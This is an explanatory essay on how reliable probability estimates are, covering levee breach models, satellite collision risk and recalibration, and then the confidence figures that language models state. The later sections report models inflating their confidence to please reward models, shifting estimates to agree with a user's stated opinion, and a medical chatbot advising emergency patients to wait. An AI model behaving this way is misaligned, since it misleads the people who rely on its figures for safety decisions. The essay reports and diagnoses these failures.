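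Low probabilities are harder to check than probabilities near 50 percent. If a dam operator claims a failure chance of one in a thousand per flood, 300 floods without a failure rule out only rates above about 1 percent, which is ten times the claimed rate.

So for events that happen once in decades, nobody can verify the final probability the way Bickel and colleagues verified rain forecasts. Engineers can check the forecast of the river's level at every high water, and the predicted water pressure inside the embankment in every wet week. But the step from pressure to breach, which contributes just as much to the 49 percent, remains almost untested. An operator who is told that the system "has been validated" should ask which parts were tested.

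### How a sound model comes to give wrong figures

A model that is well calibrated where it was developed can be badly calibrated elsewhere, most often because the base rate is different.

Levee breaches are rare, so an engineer may train a model on past cases chosen so that half the levees failed. Suppose the model is then used to monitor levees of which 1 in 20 fails under comparable high water. Its probability estimates are easiest to correct using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

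- In training, the odds before seeing any evidence were 1 (50 to 50). An estimate of 49 percent means odds of 0.49 ÷ 0.51, or 0.96. The evidence therefore multiplied the odds by 0.96.
- At the real levees, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 19, or 0.053.
- Multiplying 0.053 by 0.96 gives 0.051, which is a probability of about 5 percent.

The multiplier of 0.96 is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a breach is coming divided by its probability if one isn't. A ratio so close to 1 means that the sensor readings barely change the estimate. The 49 percent came almost entirely from the training set's base rate. At 5 percent, the operator should still evacuate the town. If the true base rate were one in a thousand, the same readings would imply a breach probability of about 0.1 percent, and evacuating would do more harm than good.

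This correction works only if the evidence that precedes a breach looks the same in both places, and often it doesn't. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a model meant for patients who see a family doctor on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 37 percent of whom had sepsis. The model still ranked patients well by risk, with a concordance statistic of 0.80 to 0.84 depending on the version, but there were 1.4 to 1.5 times as many cases as it predicted. The hospital's patients were probably sicker, and its records also used an older definition of sepsis, so adjusting the base rate alone might not correct the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's first sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer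 patients.

Models also go out of date as conditions change, which engineers call drift. At a levee, silt raises the river bed, a contractor replaces the gauges with a different make, and trees put down roots. In a hospital, doctors start ordering tests at different times. Wong and colleagues call this last kind of drift a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. The usual defence is to keep comparing estimates with outcomes. But if that takes 96 years of records, as in the calculation above, the levee will have changed several times before anyone can detect the drift.

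Inputs unlike the training data can suddenly cause errors. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) compares forecasts from the same model given different information about the ocean. The task was to give the probability that a season's temperature would stay out of the coldest third. GenCast was overconfident with one ocean input, but with a realistic, varying ocean it was very well calibrated, better than SEAS5, an established seasonal forecasting system. Calibration therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model, so certifying the model alone proves little. The levee system's inputs will be least like its training data during a record flood, when the water is higher than any level in that data.

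The last cause is that people act on warnings. Suppose the system gives a 49 percent chance of a breach on each of 100 nights, and 49 levees would indeed fail without help. The operators send out crews, who save 39 of them. The record then shows ten breaches in 100 nights, and the system seems to have exaggerated the danger almost fivefold. If an engineer therefore lowers the estimate to 10 percent and the operators keep the crews at home, 49 levees will fail over another 100 such nights.

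Whether acting on an estimate interferes with testing it depends on the action. An evacuation has no effect on the levee, so the outcome is still a fair test of the estimate. People can't change the weather in response to a forecast either, which gives weather forecasters a further advantage. In a hospital, acting on an alert can distort the test in both directions. A doctor who treats early because of a sepsis alert may prevent the organ damage that defines sepsis, which makes the alert look false. But the doctor's order for antibiotics can also make the alert look right by helping an ambiguous case qualify as sepsis.

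One remedy is to run a model without showing anyone its estimates until there are enough outcomes to check them against. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions that way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. At the levee, the authority could at least record what the crews did each night, so that an engineer can later separate the nights with sandbags from those without.

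### When worse data make a collision look less likely

Bad data ought to make an operator more worried. In spaceflight they can lower the computed risk instead.

Tracking stations estimate the paths of satellites and debris, and a program calculates the probability that two objects will collide. Oddly, past a certain point, this probability falls as the tracking becomes less precise. Engineers call this effect probability dilution, and Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) examine it in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*.

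The table covers two objects that collide if their centres come within 5 metres of each other. It uses the standard calculation, simplified by assuming that the uncertainty is the same in every direction. "Uncertainty" here means the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error.

| Uncertainty | Chance of collision if the best estimate is a miss by 25 m | Chance of collision if the best estimate is a direct hit |
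|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.2% | 18% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% | 4% |
| 100 m | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% | 0.002% |

In the middle column, the risk first rises as the tracking gets worse, because a larger error makes a 25-metre miss less certain. It then falls because the possible positions spread over such a wide area that hardly any of them lie within 5 metres. By 100 metres the two columns agree, because the figure then depends only on how poor the data are, not on whether the objects seem to be heading for each other.

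When the tracking uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the objects, the calculation always returns at least 99.5 percent confidence that they will miss, even if they are on course to collide. Balch and colleagues say ratios above ten are usual, because the objects measure metres and tracking errors usually run to hundreds of metres. They contrast this with a faulty thruster that pushes a satellite about at random, where more randomness would make a collision less likely because it changes the satellite's path, which tracking errors don't do. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) warns that analysts who take a low probability at face value are likely to call a satellite safe when it may not be.

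Even a very low threshold can miss collisions when uncertainty is large. A NASA group that monitors satellites treats any collision probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often that threshold would catch a real head-on collision. It catches 91 percent when the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined size and 65 percent when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, it catches none, because even a predicted direct hit has a probability below the threshold. For the pair in the table, that limit is about 170 metres of uncertainty.

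The International Space Station has its own thresholds for the probability of a collision. NASA explains that above 1 in 10,000, the red threshold, the station always manoeuvres if it can, and the crew shelter in a Soyuz capsule if it can't. Above 1 in 100,000, the yellow threshold, it manoeuvres if that is convenient. The flight rules make an exception where the manoeuvre would be the greater risk, according to SatNews' *NASA's Orbital Debris News…Dodging Deadly Debris = Duck + Cover (Report)* (2014). Under the cost-loss rule, the red threshold implies that a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre.

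Dilution also limits these thresholds, though less for a large station than for a small satellite. By the same simplified calculation, no estimate can reach 1 in 10,000 once the uncertainty exceeds about 71 times the combined radius. That limit is about 3.5 kilometres for a combined radius of 50 metres and about 350 metres for a radius of 5 metres. NASA also checks each collision message against "validity criteria", so that decisions rest on good data. This check matters as much as the threshold, because a low probability based on poor tracking does not show that the spacecraft is safe.

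Balch and colleagues would replace the probability altogether. Their method draws a region around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen confidence, and requires a manoeuvre if the regions overlap. This caps the chance of missing a real collision, because worse data make the regions bigger, but it can also require many manoeuvres. The station's planners had faced the same problem before launch with a simpler rule based on a fixed box around the station. The National Academies reported a projection that 200 tracked objects a year would enter a box measuring 5 by 2 by 2 kilometres. The programme wanted fewer than six manoeuvres, so it turned to a probability instead.

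### The false confidence theorem and the replies to it

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a more general problem, false confidence, which the levee can illustrate. Suppose a breach is certain tonight but nobody knows where, and the system divides the embankment into 50 equal stretches. It will assign each stretch a 2 percent probability of breaching and a 98 percent probability of holding, including the one that will fail. With 500 stretches, the false confidence in that stretch rises to 99.8 percent.

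The false confidence theorem generalises this. For any true value and any level of confidence short of certainty, there is some false statement to which the method will almost always give at least that much confidence. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that it can hold hardly any probability. The statement "the truth lies outside this region" is false, but it gets nearly all the probability. More data don't remove the problem, because one can always choose a smaller region.

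The theorem guarantees that a misleading statement exists, but it may be one that nobody cares about. Balch and colleagues accept that people must judge case by case whether the affected statements matter in practice. One affected statement, that two satellites will miss each other, plainly matters.

These low probabilities can be defended as well calibrated. Suppose 1,000 pairs of objects each have a computed collision risk of 0.5 percent. If the tracking errors behave as assumed and the objects were equally likely to be anywhere in the area beforehand, about five pairs will collide, so 0.5 percent is correct as a frequency. It looks absurd only to someone who already knows which five pairs will collide. On this view, the mistake is to treat "99.5 percent safe" as the result of a successful check, when it mostly reflects the fact that space is large and satellites are small. That seems correct,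 but the low figure still gives no warning of the five collisions. An operator with poor data should still look for better data, and shouldn't treat the low figure as a reason not to.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the standard calculation is misleading and offer a different one. In their example, two satellites will collide if they pass within 2 units of each other, and the true distance is 1.99. If tracking data put them 5 units apart, with an uncertainty of 2.5, the standard calculation gives about a 5 percent chance of a collision. Cunen and colleagues instead calculate how often tracking errors of this size would make a pair exactly 2 units apart look at least 5 units apart. This would happen 22 percent of the time, so the data do not rule out a collision. In repeated use on such a pair, their method wrongly gives more than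 95 percent confidence in a miss only 5 percent of the time.

The 22 percent measures how well the data rule out the danger. It isn't the chance of a collision, so an operator can't multiply it by the expected deaths to decide what to do. Cunen and colleagues note that experienced assessors already use a high collision probability to flag danger but don't take a low one as a guarantee of safety.

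Poor data often push the estimated chance of water overtopping a levee towards 50 percent. Dilution, in which poor data push the estimate towards zero, requires a small target, such as a satellite or a single stretch of embankment. Overtopping is a large target because any water level above the crest counts. If the forecast peak is a metre below the crest, the chance of overtopping is about 2 percent when the uncertainty is half a metre and 31 percent when it is two metres. If the forecast peak is a metre above the crest, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the chance from 98 percent to 69 percent. An estimate of 49 percent may come from precise data showing a peak about level with the crest, or from a system that has lost half its gauges. The operator should ask how many sensors are working before interpreting the estimate.

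### Repairing the figures

Engineers can correct a miscalibrated model without rebuilding it, by learning from past cases how its scores relate to outcomes. Temperature scaling is one such method, but it hardly moves a score near 49 percent. Platt scaling can, because it adds a second constant:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the natural logarithm of the raw score's odds, and an engineer chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. Changing a stretches or squeezes the scores, and changing b shifts them up or down. If a is 1 and b is −2.94, a raw 49 percent becomes 4.8 percent, the same correction as in the base-rate example.

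Platt scaling assumes that the error follows this curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts past cases by score, and wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their average frequency. Suppose events followed 10 percent of the time at a score of 20, 30 percent at 40, and 20 percent at 60, with equally many cases at each score. The method keeps 10 percent for the lowest score and gives the other two 25 percent.

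That freedom requires a lot of data. On the ten invented stretches of levee from earlier, isotonic regression would change system A's 10 percent to zero, since none of those five stretches breached, and its 50 percent to 60 percent. The measured calibration error would fall to zero. But five stretches holding is consistent with a true breach rate as high as 45 percent, so an operator who trusted the new zero would be worse off than before.

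Conformal prediction gives a list of possible outcomes instead of a corrected probability. Suppose an engineer has records of 99 past nights and wants the list to contain the true outcome 90 percent of the time. The engineer gives each night a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the system gave to what actually happened, and ranks the scores from lowest to highest. If the 90th score is 0.6, the list for a new night includes every outcome that the system gives a probability of at least 40 percent. If the new night resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90 percent chance that it falls in the first 90 and the list contains the true outcome.

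At 49 percent, the list includes both "breach" and "no breach." The operator correctly learns that the system can't predict which will happen, but that doesn't help them decide what to do about the hospital.

The 90 percent guarantee holds if the new night comes from the same mix as the recorded ones, whatever the soil, the water or the quality of the model. A changed base rate, drift or a record flood can therefore break it. The guarantee is also an average over all nights, so a list can meet it and still miss every breach. If 1 night in 20 ends in a breach, a list that always reads "no breach" is right 95 percent of the time.

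Recalibration has the same limit, since a corrected 49 percent can still be an average over clay and sand levees. An engineer can fit a separate correction for sand levees, and then for old sand levees with trees on them, but each narrower group has fewer past cases. The engineer can't fit a correction to the operator's levee on this night alone, because there is no recorded outcome to fit it to.

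Conformal prediction can provide a separate guarantee for nights that end in a breach, by ranking only those nights. Guaranteeing that "breach" is listed as possible on at least 90 percent of them requires at least nine recorded breaches. With fewer, the method can meet that guarantee only by listing "breach" as possible every night.

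## How reliable are the probabilities that language models state?

The repairs described so far all need records of past cases. A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, will give a probability without any. Suppose the levee's operator pastes the gauge readings, the patrol log and the river forecast into a language model and asks for the chance of a breach within six hours. The model returns "49 percent" and three paragraphs of reasons. This figure takes little work to get because nobody had to build a model of this levee first, but that also means nobody has checked it against the levee's history.

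### Where a stated confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. After "the chance of a breach is", the token "49" might have a probability of 20 percent and "60" a probability of 15 percent. The operator would then have a one in five chance of seeing 49 percent on the screen, and could see 60 percent after asking again.

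Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability a model writes in its answer from two other signs of confidence: its token probabilities, which users normally do not see, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one measure and poorly calibrated on another, so a claim that it "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies the measure.

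Token probabilities work best for short answers. If the operator asks whether the levee will breach, yes or no, an engineer with access to the model can read off the probability of "yes". Full sentences are harder to assess because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sentence of ten tokens at 90 percent each has a probability of about 35 percent, and a longer sentence with the same meaning has a lower one. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90 percent in this example. Most commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

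Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Disagreement can reveal that the model is guessing at a fact, but agreement can be badly misleading about a future event. If the true chance that a levee will breach is 49 percent and the model estimates it correctly, its best yes-or-no answer is "no" every time. Twenty samples would all agree, and an operator who treated agreement as certainty would conclude that the levee was safe.

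There is evidence that a language model's stated confidence reflects an internal assessment of its answer rather than a number made up on request. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, a model whose workings anyone can inspect, while it rated its answers to trivia questions. A signal of confidence appeared at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the point where it had to give a rating. When the researchers replaced the internal state at that line break with one from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also carried information that the token probabilities did not.

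So a stated confidence can reflect a real but rough assessment of an answer. Gemma's confidence had a concordance statistic of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an expected calibration error of 0.12. Kumaran and colleagues also tested only confidence in short factual answers. In the levee case, the model's answer is itself a probability, and the outcome hasn't happened yet.

### How training distorts the figure

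A language model first learns only to predict text, and at that stage its token probabilities are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Companies then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this second stage. The later versions, used in the normal chat format, were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but their average expected calibration error was 0.22, up from 0.06.

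Part of the explanation is how companies use human preferences in training. They usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and then train the language model to score well with it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. A language model can therefore raise its score by sounding more certain.

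Training on correctness alone rewards guessing, because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. A right answer also earns one point whether the model states 99 percent or 49 percent confidence, so the training does not reward accurate probabilities.

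Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a further bias, towards a model's own answers. They showed each model the same answer twice, attributed once to the model and once to the user, and asked for its confidence as a percentage. The stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer was attributed to the model. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model.

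Models can also adjust their confidence to agree with what the user seems to believe, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe. An operator who types "I think it'll hold, but what are the chances?" may get a lower estimate of failure than one who pastes in the readings without comment.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, show this problem strongly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50 percent. Most stated confidences were clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers. A rating of 49 percent would therefore be unusually low for such a model, and a rating of 95 percent would give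 almost no information about whether its answer was right.

### Questions with known answers

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the widest recent comparison of commercial models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others required precise arithmetic, a single word from a well-known book, or a fact that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability that each answer was right.

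Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the results.

| | Right answers | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.05 |
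| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 76% | 0.121 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 75% | 0.141 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.183 | 0.11 |
| Guessing at 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.34 |

One human volunteer answered the questions with internet access and one minute for each. The volunteer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got almost the same share right, but the volunteer's Brier score was far better because the volunteer's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. One person doesn't represent people in general, but the result shows that good calibration is possible in a minute, at least on questions like these.

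Newer models do not necessarily state reliable probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test, but nearly all the probabilities it stated were either about 25 percent or above 80 percent, and it often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. An operator who had tried only Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same company and generation, would not have seen this problem.

The three GPT-5 rows compare the same model at different reasoning settings, which matters in an emergency because reasoning takes time. Going from low to standard effort improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117. Going from standard to high changed it to 0.121, a difference well within the variation between runs. The share of right answers barely changed across the settings. An operator short of time would therefore have had reason to choose standard effort over low, but would have gained nothing by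 waiting for high. ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report how many seconds each setting took.

The reliability of a model's stated confidence also depends on how hard the question is. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and got 79 percent right. Their stated confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

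One test by Michael and colleagues is closer to the levee case, because it concerns events outside the model. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. Five reasoning models stated 53.5 percent on average, when the true chance was 54.2 percent. Six ordinary chat models stated 66.5 percent, when the true chance was 52.8 percent.

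The reasoning models did well on this test, but life tables are published, and nobody has published a table of breaches for levees like this one. The models also overestimated the chance of unlikely events. For guesses that had to be right within a year, they stated 34 percent on average when the true chance was under 10 percent. A levee breach is unlikely on most nights, so the same error would produce many alarming estimates.

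Some of the models also rounded their probabilities. In this test, GPT-4o did so every time and DeepSeek-R1 in 29 percent of cases. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 or 10 will report an estimate of 49 percent as 50, which is the hospital's threshold.

### Fifty-two percent that meant five

A more recent study produced figures close to the operator's own. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem, then spent about three weeks working on the problems. Eight had already been solved when it gave the probabilities and five were badly posed, which left 87.

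The model solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its average stated chance was 61.7 percent.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Stating 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10 percent every time about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues noticed that the model often treated a promising first step as if it were most of a proof.

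The model's ranking of the problems was better than the probabilities it stated. The area under the curve was 0.714, where 0.5 would be chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones. But with only nine successes, the true value of the ranking score could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, by a standard approximation. The nine successes were also not all independent, since the model solved two of the problems with one argument and three with another.

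If the levee figure were inflated to the same degree, the true chance of a breach would be about 5 percent, which would change neither of the operator's decisions. The danger is greater if the screen shows 55 percent, because the operator would then move the patients. Moving them would cause 4 expected deaths, while leaving them in place would cause only 0.4.

There are two good reasons not to apply the correction to a levee. First, the model was estimating its own ability, and it could do that poorly yet still make good estimates about rivers. Second, the model chose the problems. If its estimates scatter around the truth, the problems it rated above 50 percent will include many that it rated too high and few that it rated too low. A fairer test would have used problems that someone else picked. But alarms can create the same bias. If a monitoring system pages the operator only when its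 estimate passes 40 percent, overestimates will be more common among the estimates the operator sees than in the full record.

### Forecasts of real events

Language models have become much better at predicting real-world events. The main public test is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, models taking the test give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so they can't have learned the outcomes in training. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases of conflicts, prices and economic statistics.

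The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Its earlier analysis, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

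"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a test with few resolved questions can miss a real difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the human scores come from a single round of forecasting in 2024, while the models keep improving and new ones keep entering. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer. The objection is still fair, and the institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026. On questions from prediction markets, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports a score of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system, on a scale where 50 is as good as a coin toss and 100 is perfect.

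Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which programs and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that in earlier tournaments the professionals scored higher than the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the gap in one quarter could have been chance. This kind of test deserves more trust than the papers that claim that models beat superforecasters on past questions, because many of those papers report that information about the outcomes may have leaked into their tests.

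An operator will often have another forecast, so it matters how much a language model adds to it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested this on 4,974 questions. The best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, while an outside forecast, recalibrated on earlier outcomes, scored 0.076. Combining the two gave 0.073, about 3 percent better than the outside forecast alone. If the operator at the levee has a hydraulic model's estimate, these results suggest adjusting it only slightly in response to a language model's 49 percent.

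These scores are averages over thousands of questions, many with probabilities far from 50 percent, so they don't show how often events happened when a model gave a probability of 49 percent. The questions in the Metaculus tournament also resolved over months, from January to May. Good forecasts of elections and prices are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that a model can estimate the danger from a muddy trickle at the foot of an embankment.

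### Chatbots in medical emergencies

The closest tests of language models on emergencies come from medicine. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people how soon to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). For clear emergencies, it advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52 percent).

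The figure comes from only two medical situations, and one of them, a severe asthma attack, accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 answers. It made errors when the danger lay in how the patient's condition was changing. In the asthma case, it mentioned the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood and then argued that this didn't prove that breathing was about to fail. A levee can present the same difficulty if each reading looks tolerable but the trend is dangerous.

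In borderline cases, adding a remark from a friend or relative, such as "my friend said it's nothing serious," raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 percent. This supports the worry that an operator who mentions an opinion while asking for an estimate could influence the answer.

Newer models have done better, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of urgency 89 percent of the time. Half of its cases were emergencies, so sending everyone to hospital would have been right 50 percent of the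 time without missing an emergency.

None of this shows whether the chatbots said they were less certain when they were wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health for its confidence with every recommendation, but their paper doesn't report how that confidence compared with its mistakes. The closest medical evidence comes from *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested somewhat older models on explaining scans to patients. The correlation between self-rated certainty and accuracy was never above 0.124, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models presented 88 percent of their worst errors with high confidence.

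Errors in a recommendation are also harder to diagnose than errors in a probability. A chatbot that wrongly tells an asthma patient to wait may have underestimated the chance that breathing will fail, or it may have estimated that chance correctly but applied too high a threshold for going to hospital. These errors need different remedies, and the advice alone doesn't show which one occurred. This is a reason for an operator to ask a language model for the probability and apply the threshold separately.

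### Better figures through training, sampling and records

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues proposed this score in 2026:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the squared difference between z and c, as in the Brier score, so the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then the square of that chance, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

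When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with this reward, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is because the model learns only from the confidence figures it outputs. If it outputs "95 percent" almost every time, it rarely learns what reward "49 percent" would have received. It can then lower its average confidence without learning which answers deserve less confidence. When the trained model moved from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1 percent, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7 percent.

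Wang and colleagues' solution is to show the model a wide range of probabilities first. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the percentage of all 50 that were right and its own score, which is 100 percent if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70 percent for each right answer and 20 percent for each wrong one, so the targets average 40 percent, the true rate. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target before applying the reward. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination with five training methods across 16 sets of questions. This training requires questions whose answers a program can check, and very few such questions can be drawn from levee breaches.

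Models are biased towards their own answers, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present the answer as if the user had written it and then ask the model for its confidence. This requires no retraining, and it reduced the expected calibration error of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. They tested it on exam questions, and it may not work on forecasts.

Sampling can help with factual questions, but it requires running the model many times. Some researchers have tried to get the same benefit without the repeated runs by training a model to state the level of agreement that repeated samples would show. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that this failed on a small model when carried out as planned, and worked only after an unplanned change. Small models need the help most. According to the same paper, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence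 over 90 percent of the time, whether right or wrong. Some can't reliably state a figure at all. In a trial for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), one small model for interpreting images produced a readable number for only one item in five, even with the best of three prompts.

Engineers with access to a model's internal state don't have to rely on the probability it states. They can train a probe, a small program that predicts from that state whether the model's answer will be right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe to decide how many attempts to make at each question, and this method solved more questions than dividing the attempts evenly. Using the model's stated confidence worked about as well, so an operator who can only read the text may not be at much of a disadvantage.

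The remaining option is to recalibrate the model's probabilities using logged outcomes, treating the model as Brier treated his rain forecaster. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, a simple pool of forecasts recalibrated with isotonic regression beat the outside forecast by 1.9 percent, and the most elaborate method beat it by 3.6 percent. Recalibration can help more when the original errors are larger. For example, someone with the record of the 87 mathematics problems could read "52 percent" as "about 5 percent" and be much closer to the truth on similar problems.

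But a log covers only one version of one model, and a company may replace that version within months. The operator cannot look up the new version's record. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none of them included any measure of calibration, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had.

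### When the model itself is short of time

Researchers have begun to test language models under limits on computing, usually set in tokens. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) compares limits of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 reasoning tokens. At each limit it subtracts accuracy from average stated confidence, and it concludes that higher limits can cause overconfidence. A model can become more overconfident even as its answers improve. If a higher limit raises accuracy from 60 to 65 percent and average confidence from 70 to 85 percent, overconfidence doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-5's better Brier score at standard effort doesn't contradict this, because that score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

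A token limit can also leave a model with no answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore predicts a model's success without relying on the model's stated confidence. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, its prediction of how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed was 1.9 percentage points too low on average.

It may be possible to save time without a fixed limit on reasoning. In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to decide when a model can stop reasoning. On a standard set of mathematics problems, their method reduced computation by 67 percent, compared with 25 percent for a simpler version, and the error rate stayed low.

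These studies use questions with fixed answers. A token limit also differs from a time limit, because the same number of tokens takes longer on a busy server. None of the studies described here tested a language model's calibration during a live emergency, and the medical ones used written cases with no deadline. There is therefore no good evidence on whether a stated probability of 49 percent deserves more trust after ten minutes of computing than after ten seconds.

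A levee authority could collect some of that evidence itself. At every high water, it could give the model the live readings and a two-minute limit, and log its answers. Breaches would be too rare to score the model's estimates of them, so the authority could also ask for the chance that the river will pass a given mark by morning, since the outcome would be known every time.

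## What does time pressure do to people who are advised by a machine?

Even a well-calibrated estimate can do harm if a hurried operator misuses it. A deadline might make the operator rely more on the machine, make worse decisions, or both.

Psychologists measure reliance with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the machine's that the person ends up moving:

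weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − own estimate)

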